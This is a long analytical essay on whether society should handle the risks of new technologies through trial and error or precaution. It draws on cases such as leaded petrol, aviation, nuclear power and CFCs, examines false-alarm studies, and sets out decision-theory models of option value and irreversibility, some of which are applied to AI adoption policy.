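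The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will keep having accidents however much their operators learn. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so small faults combine into something that designers did not foresee and operators do not understand at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means one failure leads to the next too quickly for anybody to step in. Three Mile Island was his main example. Engineers can fix each fault after an accident, but the equipment they add may create new ways for faults to combine. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep and improve aircraft.

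Wildavsky had a similar worry about extra equipment, and in one chapter of his book he asks whether adding safety devices to nuclear plants makes them safer. His case for resilience relies on backups and on spreading risks among many independent parts. He accepted that backups work only if they do not fail along with the part they replace. Short, citing Perrow, calls this condition critical, because large, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents.

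The evidence on Perrow's claim is mixed. Airliners are complicated and leave their crews little time to react, yet the risk of death per boarding has fallen about fortyfold since the early 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil nuclear power as a success as well. It attributes this to competent organisations running a small number of plants and building precaution into equipment, training and daily routine. I think Perrow was right that learning will not eliminate such accidents but underestimated how much rarer it can make them when there are enough flights and near misses to study. Reactors have provided much less to learn from, and researchers still disagree about whether their operators have been learning.

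### Mistakes that leave nobody to learn

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) thought that people had been able to cope with earlier technologies partly because the industrial revolution could always spread over more territory, which absorbed the tensions it caused. He observed that people used faster machines mainly to do things on a larger scale rather than to save time, until the scale approached that of the whole earth. He also feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side had time to develop a countermeasure.

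Von Neumann nevertheless could see only one safeguard, a "sequence of small, correct decisions". In the essay's closing passage, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he found hope because people had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". Supporters of trial and error can fairly quote this ending. But he opened the essay by explaining why the past is a poorer guide than it used to be, and he admitted that nobody could say how the crisis would end.

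In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that trial and error won't work for existential risks, which he defines as those that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He writes that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and disasters like Chernobyl by trial and error because there were always survivors to learn from them, but human extinction would leave none. He concludes that people must anticipate such dangers and pay for prevention in advance.

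Unprecedented catastrophes are a serious problem for Wildavsky's conditions. Nobody can say when or how one will happen, or how likely it is, so following his rule would usually mean relying on resilience when resilience is impossible. In the interview with Phillips, he considered the fear that genetically engineered organisms might cause a disaster once they were released. He said it would be foolish to hold back, because even the critics thought a disaster very unlikely and the benefits were large and close, but he did not consider how bad the disaster might be.

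Wildavsky had partly accepted the point ten years before his book, however. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they worried that a society has limited resources to guard against an endless list of possible nightmares. Bostrom's list, for example, includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that somebody switches it off.

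But taking a worst-case scenario seriously does not always require much sacrifice. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did some calculations and concluded that it would not. Thierer also accepts an exception for extreme physical harm, though he thinks such cases are extremely rare. So the two sides agree that trial and error is wrong for some dangers, and mostly disagree about how many new technologies pose them.

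### Leaded petrol

Dealing with risks as they arise can fail even when the harm falls far short of extinction. Doctors foresaw the danger of leaded petrol when stopping it would have been cheap, yet phasing it out worldwide took almost a century.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Knocking, in which some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too early, prevented carmakers from building more powerful and efficient engines. Alcohol also worked, but an engine needed far more of it, and General Motors could not patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

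People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. The dispute was whether the small amounts in exhaust would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop very gradually. Nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, he said, and many would own cars that could run on nothing else, "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". He described entrenchment 55 years before Collingridge's book, which uses lead in petrol as an example.

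The makers of the lead additive suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, argued that one might control lead inside a factory but not across a whole country. Frank Howard, who represented the makers, called the additive an apparent gift of God and said it would be a blunder to abandon it "merely because of our fears".

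The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded petrol and some not. They found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol as long as proper rules governed its sale and use. But it warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and sales resumed. By the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead.

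For the next forty years, the industry paid for most of the research. The leading expert was Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. Kehoe held that people naturally absorb and excrete some lead, and that it is harmless below a certain level. To find the natural level, he tested villagers in a remote part of Mexico who had hardly any contact with cars. They had lead in their bodies too, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

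In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had struggled with lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that schoolchildren with a lot of lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with little, after adjusting for differences between their families.

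By then the United States was already reducing lead, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Congress had passed a law against smog in 1970, and from 1975 carmakers met its standards with converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began to limit lead on health grounds, and the makers of the additive sued and lost.

The reduction finally provided the evidence that had been missing since 1925. Between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead that refiners used in petrol fell by about half, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. In 1985 the EPA calculated that removing most of the remaining lead would bring benefits worth more than ten times the cost. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. (Many small American aircraft still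 burn it.)

Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead, mostly from exhaust, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. The estimate is rough because they had to infer childhood exposure before 1976 largely from petrol consumption. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is based on a global extrapolation in a 2011 study, and I would not rely on it heavily. If it is even roughly right, leaded petrol exhaust was killing about as many people each year as road crashes do now.

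### Why did a foreseen harm last so long?

The Collingridge dilemma only partly explains why Henderson and Hamilton's warning went unheeded. Change was hard by the 1960s, as Collingridge would have expected, but in 1925 it was still easy, and critics had already seen the need for it. They lacked proof, and the committee put the burden of proof on them.

Proof was hard to get because the harm was small for each person and spread over everyone. A child who lost four IQ points had no symptoms to take to a doctor. Once leaded petrol was in use everywhere, researchers also had almost no unexposed people to use for comparison, as Kehoe's study in Mexico shows. People could learn that cars were dangerous from crashes, but they could learn about the harm from lead only through careful measurement, and for decades the people with the money to do that research were those selling lead.

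The people who could have corrected the harm also had little reason to. Oil companies and carmakers profited from leaded petrol and drivers got better engines, while the children who breathed the exhaust weren't customers. Even in the 1970s, concern that lead damaged catalytic converters probably did as much to get it removed from petrol as concern that it harmed children.

Neither Wildavsky's conditions nor More's principle would clearly have stopped leaded petrol in 1925. Doctors knew what kind of harm to expect and that the remedy was to leave the lead out, but nobody knew how likely harm was at such low doses. Wildavsky could fairly blame the missing research rather than trial and error, but that means trial and error works only if someone is responsible for looking for harm.

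The case is not an argument for forgoing cars either. Hamilton and Henderson objected to one additive, and without it, drivers would still have had cars, though with weaker engines or more expensive fuel for a time.

### Five conditions for correction

Learning from crashes and failing to learn from lead suggest a test for when it is reasonable to deal with a harm as it arises:

1. **The harm is visible.** People notice it soon after it begins.
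2. **It is traceable.** They can tell what caused it.
3. **It is bounded.** The worst that could happen before anyone corrects it would leave a society able to recover.
4. **It is correctable.** People can change or withdraw the technology at a bearable cost, and doing so stops the harm.
5. **Someone has the power and the motive to correct it.**

The table applies the test to harms from the three technologies.

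| Harm | Visible | Traceable | Bounded | Correctable | Power and motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crashes | At once | Usually, from the wreckage | Yes | Yes | Strong, since airlines lose customers |
| Car crashes | At once | To drivers early, to car design late | Yes | Yes | Weak until governments acted |
| Smog | Yes | From the early 1950s | Yes | Yes | Weak until governments acted |
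| Lead in exhaust | Only by measurement | With difficulty | Yes, but worldwide | Yes, but not for children already harmed | Weak for fifty years |
| Carbon dioxide from exhaust | Only by measurement | Yes | Uncertain | Very slowly | Weak |
| Reactor accidents | Meltdowns yes, most cancers no | Meltdowns yes, most cancers no | So far | Other reactors yes, polluted land slowly | Strong for owners |

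Airliner crashes come closest to meeting every condition, and airlines corrected their causes fastest. The exceptions involve the fifth condition. After the first 737 MAX crash, the harm was visible and officials had traced its cause, but Boeing and its regulator had reasons to keep the aircraft flying. Car crashes meet the first condition just as well, but their causes took longer to correct because courts blamed drivers, and because carmakers lost few customers when pedestrians died.

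The hardest condition to judge in advance is whether the harm is bounded. Taleb and colleagues distinguish local harms from those that spread and cause irreversible damage everywhere. Car crashes have killed tens of millions of people, but they are clearly local harms, because no crash makes the next one more likely or worse. The carbon dioxide cars emit, however, mixes through the whole atmosphere, and much of it stays there for centuries. If all drivers stopped burning petrol tomorrow, most of the warming they had already caused would remain.

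Reactor accidents do better on this test than their reputation suggests. A meltdown destroys an asset worth billions, so owners have a strong motive to prevent another. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But secrecy can prevent even the first condition from being met. Soviet officials admitted the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The spread of nuclear weapons, like bombing, does not meet the conditions of power and motive, because the people who could stop the harm often want to be able to cause it.

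The test comes from these cases, so we should expect it to fit them. Refrigerants provide a partial check. Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed entirely harmless in 1930. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Governments acted much faster on CFCs than on lead, even though doctors had foreseen the harm from lead and nobody had foreseen the harm from CFCs. The test can explain this, because by 1987 satellites and ground stations had made the damage visible, chemists could trace it to CFCs, and the largest manufacturer expected to profit from selling substitutes.

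Failing some of the five conditions is more serious than failing others. A government can make a hidden harm visible by paying for measurements, and can give a company a motive to reduce harm by making it liable for damage. If the United States had paid for the research that its committee requested in 1926, it might have learned about the harm from lead decades earlier, at trivial cost. But a government has no comparable remedy once a harm turns out to have no limit.

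## Are these three technologies a fair sample?

People who argue from precedent cite cars, aircraft and nuclear power, but rarely leaded petrol, although drivers used it for most of a century. One good counterexample is enough to refute the rule that foreseeable risks always justify forgoing a technology, but showing that a new technology will probably turn out well requires examples typical of dangerous technologies in general, including the ones people abandoned and forgot.

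### Choosing among survivors

Suppose a country adopts 100 dangerous technologies, of which 60 prove worth having and 40 do not. Fifty years later, people still use 54 of the good ones and only 6 of the bad ones. Somebody who looks for precedents among the 60 still in use would conclude that adopting a dangerous technology turns out well 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If she picks three of the surviving technologies at random, the chance that all three are good is about 72%, compared with about 21% if she had picked from the original 100.

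A search for precedents misses technologies such as hydrogen airships, which hardly anyone now cites. They carried paying passengers before airliners did. Britain gave them up after the R101 crashed in October 1930, killing 48 people, and Germany did so after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

Survivorship bias excludes any technology that killed everyone from the sample, because nobody would be left to cite it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each adopt 20 technologies, every one of which has a 5% chance of ending the civilisation. About 360 civilisations survive all 20, and historians in each can truthfully write that their civilisation has survived every technology it adopted. Historians in another 1,000 civilisations, whose technologies carry no such risk, can truthfully write the same thing.

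An outsider who thought the two kinds of civilisation equally likely, and then watched one survive, should become about 74% confident that its technologies were safe (1,000 of the 1,360 survivors had safe ones). Researchers disagree about whether the civilisation's own members can reason the same way. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people underestimate the risk of civilisation-ending disasters when they judge by their own past, because they could not have lived to observe one. Critics reply that survival is still less likely in a dangerous world, so it is some evidence of safety. Even if the critics are right, the evidence is modest, and it can come only from technologies that could have ended civilisation. A century of driving is no evidence about that kind of risk, because car crashes could never have ended civilisation.

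### Late Lessons from Early Warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has the opposite bias. The agency asked experts to work out when the first warnings about a hazard appeared, how people used or ignored them, and what followed. Agriculture XPRT lists the 14 cases, which include asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported on the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last kind of asbestos in 1999.

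According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, all the cases in that volume were missed warnings. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in environmental and occupational health. They looked for authors who already knew each subject well. For example, Herbert Needleman, who had measured lead in children's teeth, co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol.

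Starting from known harms and looking for people who predicted them is a sensible way to find out why governments ignore good warnings, but it cannot show how often warnings are good. The search will usually succeed, because somebody worries about almost everything. The collection also treats very different delays alike. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, only four years after chemists warned about them, whereas action on asbestos took a century.

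Cars would fit in the collection too, yet most people think they were worth having. A correct warning can be a reason to make a technology safer without being a reason to forgo it, so even a perfect count of correct warnings would not show whether premise 3 of the argument from precedent is true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have their own lists, mostly of health scares they consider baseless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) set out to check these lists in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases, most of them from a few books by critics, including one by Wildavsky.

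A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The researchers looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies, then in national reviews, and then in scientific journals. They usually rejected a case if expert panels disagreed, and only four cases met the standard.

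| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the number of false alarms they found is low in large part because of the tests they used. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it failed the first test because no government restricted the vaccine. In an article on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected to this requirement and to the subjective scale of confidence.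 In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) complained that the criteria label many very uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

The second test puts the burden of proof on whoever says a warning was false. This makes a large difference because 32 cases are undecided, and some of those cases look different now. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. In 2016 the American National Academies found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale had harmed anyone's health, though that does not settle the ecological worries.

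Hansen and Tickner's treatment of nuclear power is also unconvincing. They declined to count it as a false alarm partly because reactors were expensive and produced dangerous waste. The cost helps explain why construction stopped, but it does not show that the fear of accidents was justified. They also wrongly wrote that the Rasmussen report left out human error.

Two of the four accepted cases did not involve refusing a technology. In 1971 American officials expected a crop disease to return as badly as the year before, so they had farmers plant extra corn. In 1976 the precaution was itself the large-scale use of a medical technology, as President Ford tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme because it seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease.

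The other two were saccharin, which had to carry a cancer warning, and food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to approve. Saccharin stayed on sale and scientists kept testing irradiated food, so evidence could accumulate that both were safe. A ban that stops people from using or studying a harmless technology also stops them from discovering that it is harmless, so the worst false alarms may be the hardest to identify.

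The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, in a book reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took the cases from a 1977 work by Edward Lawless, which is a better list because Lawless chose them for the public argument they caused, not for how they turned out. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so about 42% were false, compared with under 5% in the review of 88 cases. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

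Mazur's figure is a better guide to how often public alarms about technology are wrong, but it comes from only 31 cases and one country's press. It also leaves out warnings that never became controversies.

### Technologies people gave up

Britain had just scrapped its last big airship when Baldwin told the Commons in 1932 that mankind had never gone back on an invention. Governments have since given up inventions more important than the airship.

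The United States developed biological weapons for a quarter of a century, renounced them in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Nearly every country has since joined the 1972 treaty that bans them. The Soviet Union joined too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military plants and killed at least 66 people. The United States gave up fairly little by renouncing these weapons, because it could rely on nuclear weapons.

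**Nuclear explosives for civil engineering.** From 1957 American scientists planned to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. A 1962 test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth. Other explosions released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The programme ended in 1977. Soviet engineers set off more than 120 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, including some to put out gas fires, and stopped in 1988.

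**Human reproductive cloning.** Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, *WIRED* magazine spent five years arguing that human cloning was coming and that people should get used to it. The argument was that if the American government would not pay for it, a rogue laboratory or China would do it. Chinese scientists did clone monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, and few people seem to want it. The norm against editing the genes of embryos was weaker in practice, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018. A court sent him to prison for three years.

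Baldwin's claim is therefore false as a general statement, though people still know how to make all of these things. He was closer to the truth about inventions that give one country a large military advantage. The Soviet programme shows how hard it is to be sure that a rival has given up such a weapon. Nuclear excavation and cloning were easier to stop because their benefits were small or doubtful.

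AI Impacts, an American research group, has looked for cases in which the benefits were large. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects technologies that somebody could have profited from but did not pursue, because of harms that would have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

- **Nuclear power**, in the countries that restricted or abandoned it. The group puts the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
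- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The group estimates that doing without them cost 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic.
- **Geoengineering**, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits about a thousand times larger by mid-century.

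These numbers are very rough. In a summary of the project, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group mentions only "many thousands of lives" for the vaccine trials. The estimate for geoengineering assumes that it would work without serious side effects, which nobody knows. Opponents have blocked experiments partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and without experiments nobody can show it. (In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund some small outdoor tests.)

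The summary also gives the best reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting temptation. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would not have earned most of the value of the lives this saved, and much of the benefit of a nuclear plant goes to people who breathe cleaner air without paying for it. The companies and officials who made the decisions may therefore have given up much less than society did. The group also found its cases by looking for restraint, so the cases cannot show how common it is.

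### Which class does a new technology belong to?

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. He asked what one should advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. The man belongs to both groups, and the advice depends on which one is used. Lead in petrol presented the same difficulty in 1923. It was an improvement to the car, and most such improvements had turned out well, but it was also a poison that would end up in everyone's air.

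In Venn's example, the best answer would come from records of English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them. A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer members. For a new technology, the most relevant class would contain earlier technologies whose worst accidents were about as bad, spread about as fast and were about as easy to reverse, but there may be few or none.

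Three cases would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample. If half of all dangerous technologies turned out badly, three random ones would all turn out well one time in eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 63%. Ruling out failure rates above 1% would take 299 successes in a row. Cars, aircraft and reactors are also not independent cases, because the same few rich countries, with similar courts, newspapers and engineers, developed all of them.

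*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses different cases, comparing AI mainly with the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. It came out of a 2024 request by the governor of California for academics' advice on regulating the most advanced AI systems. The internet's designers built it for a small community who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, but by the time the network was open to business, its weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove easily. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused disease and paid for research to cast doubt on it. Oil companies predicted global warming fairly accurately in private while calling it uncertain in public.

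Bommasani and colleagues concluded from these cases that governments should act early, make companies disclose what they know, and have outsiders check it. They had deliberately picked moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so it is not surprising that regulation looks important in their history. They also said explicitly that they were not accusing AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies.

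The choice of technology does not determine the lesson either. Thierer used the internet to argue against early regulation. The California report also cites the car, but only for its seat belts, as evidence that a government can require safety equipment without making a product less useful. All the main comparisons, such as cars and aircraft, are with technologies that people adopted on a huge scale. This sample can help a government decide how to regulate a technology, but it includes no society that did without one.

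## How should one choose between going ahead, waiting and refusing?

Historical cases give at best a rough estimate of the odds that a new technology will turn out badly, and someone still has to decide how to act on those odds. Economists usually compare options by expected value, the average of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that wins 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2 has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2.

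This comparison can mislead if the decision is framed as now or never, because people can often decide later, when they know more. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until then. A shopper who pays a little extra for a coat she can return is buying option value.

### A technology that lasts ten years

Suppose a technology will be useful for ten years. With probability 0.8 it is safe and yields a benefit of 10 a year. With probability 0.2 it is harmful and yields a net loss of 30 a year. One year of use reveals which it is. So does one year of study, which costs nothing but time. There are four options:

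1. **Refuse.** The result is 0.
2. **Go ahead with no way back.** The average year is worth 2, so ten years are worth 20.
3. **Go ahead, but withdraw after a year if the technology is harmful.** This is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74.
4. **Study for a year, then adopt only if the technology is safe.** This is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

Going ahead has an expected value of 74 if the technology can be withdrawn and 20 if it cannot, so the ability to withdraw is worth 54. Compared with going ahead and withdrawing if necessary, study gives up an expected benefit of 8 in the first year and avoids an expected loss of 6, so its expected value is 2 lower. If withdrawal is impossible, the expected value of study is 52 higher than that of going ahead.

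The loss in the first year of harm could also be much larger than 30. If it is L, going ahead with the option to withdraw is worth 80 − 0.2L. Study is still worth 72, because nobody uses the technology if it is harmful.

| First-year loss L | Go ahead, withdraw if harmful | Study first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74 | 72 | 0 |
| 40 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 72 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
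| 1,000 | −120 | 72 | 0 |

Study is better than going ahead once L exceeds 40, and refusing is better than going ahead once L exceeds 400. But refusing is never better than study here, however large L is. So anyone who wants to forgo a technology because it could do terrible harm needs a further reason, such as that study cannot settle the question, that study is itself dangerous, or that somebody will use the technology whatever the study finds.

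People rarely know L exactly, but they may be able to judge whether it is above or below 40. That threshold rises to 490 if the chance of harm is 2% and falls to 10 if it is 50%. If nobody can estimate the chance of harm even roughly, people can't use this method and may have to fall back on something like Gardiner's version of maximin.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

The large advantage of study when there is no way back is an example of a general result. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness. People can preserve the land now and develop it later, but they cannot do the reverse. If they expect to learn more about its value, preserving it has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. This holds even for people who are not averse to risk. The French economist Claude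 Henry published a similar result the same year. It can therefore be right to postpone a project whose expected value is positive, as with the technology worth 20 now but 72 after a year of study.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that this extra value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, and that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. Germany, for example, cannot cheaply get back the reactors it is dismantling. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who dies while regulators study a drug gains nothing from its approval.

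### If only use reveals the harm

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) called this "independent learning". The assumption fits the Comet poorly, because the aircraft's weakness became known only after it had carried passengers.

Suppose that study reveals nothing about the ten-year technology. After a year of waiting, people face the same odds with nine years left, and going ahead is worth 66 instead of 74. Waiting is then pointless, and they should go ahead unless L exceeds 400. So when L is 100 or 300, people should use the technology immediately unless study works, in which case they should study it first.

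The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argued that if regulators learn about AI's harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals those harms sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

But people can start using a technology without using it everywhere. Suppose a one-year trial at a tenth of the full scale reveals the harm equally well and does a tenth of the damage. The trial is worth 72.8 − 0.02L, so it is better than full adoption when L is above 40 and better than refusing when L is below 3,640. This supports the small trials that Popper and Wildavsky favoured. The argument fails if the trial is too small to reveal the harm, or if the harm doesn't shrink with the trial, as with an organism that can spread from a single field.

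Most studies detect some harms and miss others. The Surgeon General's committee, for example, missed the harm from leaded petrol. If a year of study would identify half of all harmful technologies and never classify a safe one as harmful, waiting is worthwhile only if L exceeds 80.

### Does expecting to learn justify caution now?

With many pollutants, people choose how much to use, and the harm depends on how much has built up. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled whether people should consume less at the start because they expect scientists to learn more. In the first period, people consume something that may be toxic. Scientists then learn more about how toxic it is. In the second period, people decide how much more to consume, and they suffer damage from the total that remains.

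Expecting to learn more gives people a reason to put off sacrifices, because better information will make later decisions more efficient. But it also makes their future consumption more variable, since they will consume a lot if the news is good and little if it is bad. Cautious people prepare for that by cutting back now.

The balance depends on risk aversion, which is a dislike of uncertain results, and on prudence, which is a tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is at least twice as large as risk aversion. (If v is the utility function, which measures how much people value each level of consumption, −v‴/v″ must be at least twice −v″/v′.)

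For the utility functions that economists use most, this means a number called relative risk aversion must be below 1. At exactly 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor. Economists often assume a value of 2 or more, at which doubling consumption adds less to the welfare of the rich than of the poor. With such values, the prospect of learning is a reason to consume more now, unless irreversibility changes this conclusion.

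In one of their simulations, with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the toxic substance later, consumption fell below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, irreversibility and the prospect of learning had opposite effects on consumption, which could rise or fall overall. So the prospect of more research does not by itself justify either precaution or delay. This is less favourable to the precautionary principle than Arrow and Fisher's result, in which learning always strengthens the case for preservation.

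### How fast should people adopt a new technology?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI. The technology speeds up growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan in the model is to adopt gradually, beginning with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up later.

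In their main illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The chance of a disaster ever coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

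Surprisingly, the better technology should take longer to spread, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. When growth is rapid, waiting also loses little output compared with the output still to come. By their formula, the first sectors should switch sooner to the faster-growing technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait much longer. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

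The model assumes that people learn as much about a technology when hardly anyone uses it as when everyone does. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable for misuses that people can recognise early, but accept that otherwise there is a case for experimenting in a few sectors. Gans shows how much the model's conclusions depend on this assumption.

Developers may also learn about dangers before regulators do. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo found that the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever a developer might privately learn, is to leave development untaxed up to a fixed limit and then stop it. A regulator who is also learning can move the limit.

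In these models, a single authority sets the rules, but countries and companies often compete. Suppose two countries are considering the ten-year technology, and harm from either country's use falls fully on both but is no worse if both use it. If one goes ahead, the other suffers the same loss whatever it does, so it gains nothing by waiting and giving up the first year's benefits. When L is above 40, each country would wait if it were sure the other would, but go ahead if it expected the other to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this kind of competition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, which is much like not knowing how many harms a year of study would catch.

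### When the worst case has no limit

An expected value is useful only if it approaches a finite limit as one includes rarer and worse outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a hundred times less likely. These losses add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected loss, which never exceeds about 1.11. If each tenfold increase makes the loss only five times less likely, they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected loss has no limit. Economists call a probability distribution fat-tailed if the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks unusually slowly as they become more extreme.

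Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that some real decisions are like this. People have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data and can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks, so extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Each unit of consumption also matters more to people the poorer a catastrophe makes them. His "dismal theorem" proves that, under fairly general conditions, this effect outweighs the declining probability of worse catastrophes, so there is no limit to what people should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

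Weitzman's example was global warming. From 22 studies, he roughly estimated a 5% chance that temperatures would rise by more than 10°C over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. Climate scientists have since narrowed the range of estimates. He avoided an infinite answer by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but nobody knows what that value should be, and the result depended heavily on it.

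If L has no limit, going ahead with the ten-year technology is worse than refusing it, even if the chance of harm is one in a billion. If L is a million, study has to reduce the chance of harm from one in five to less than about one in 11,000 before adoption is worthwhile, and few studies of anything new could justify that much confidence.

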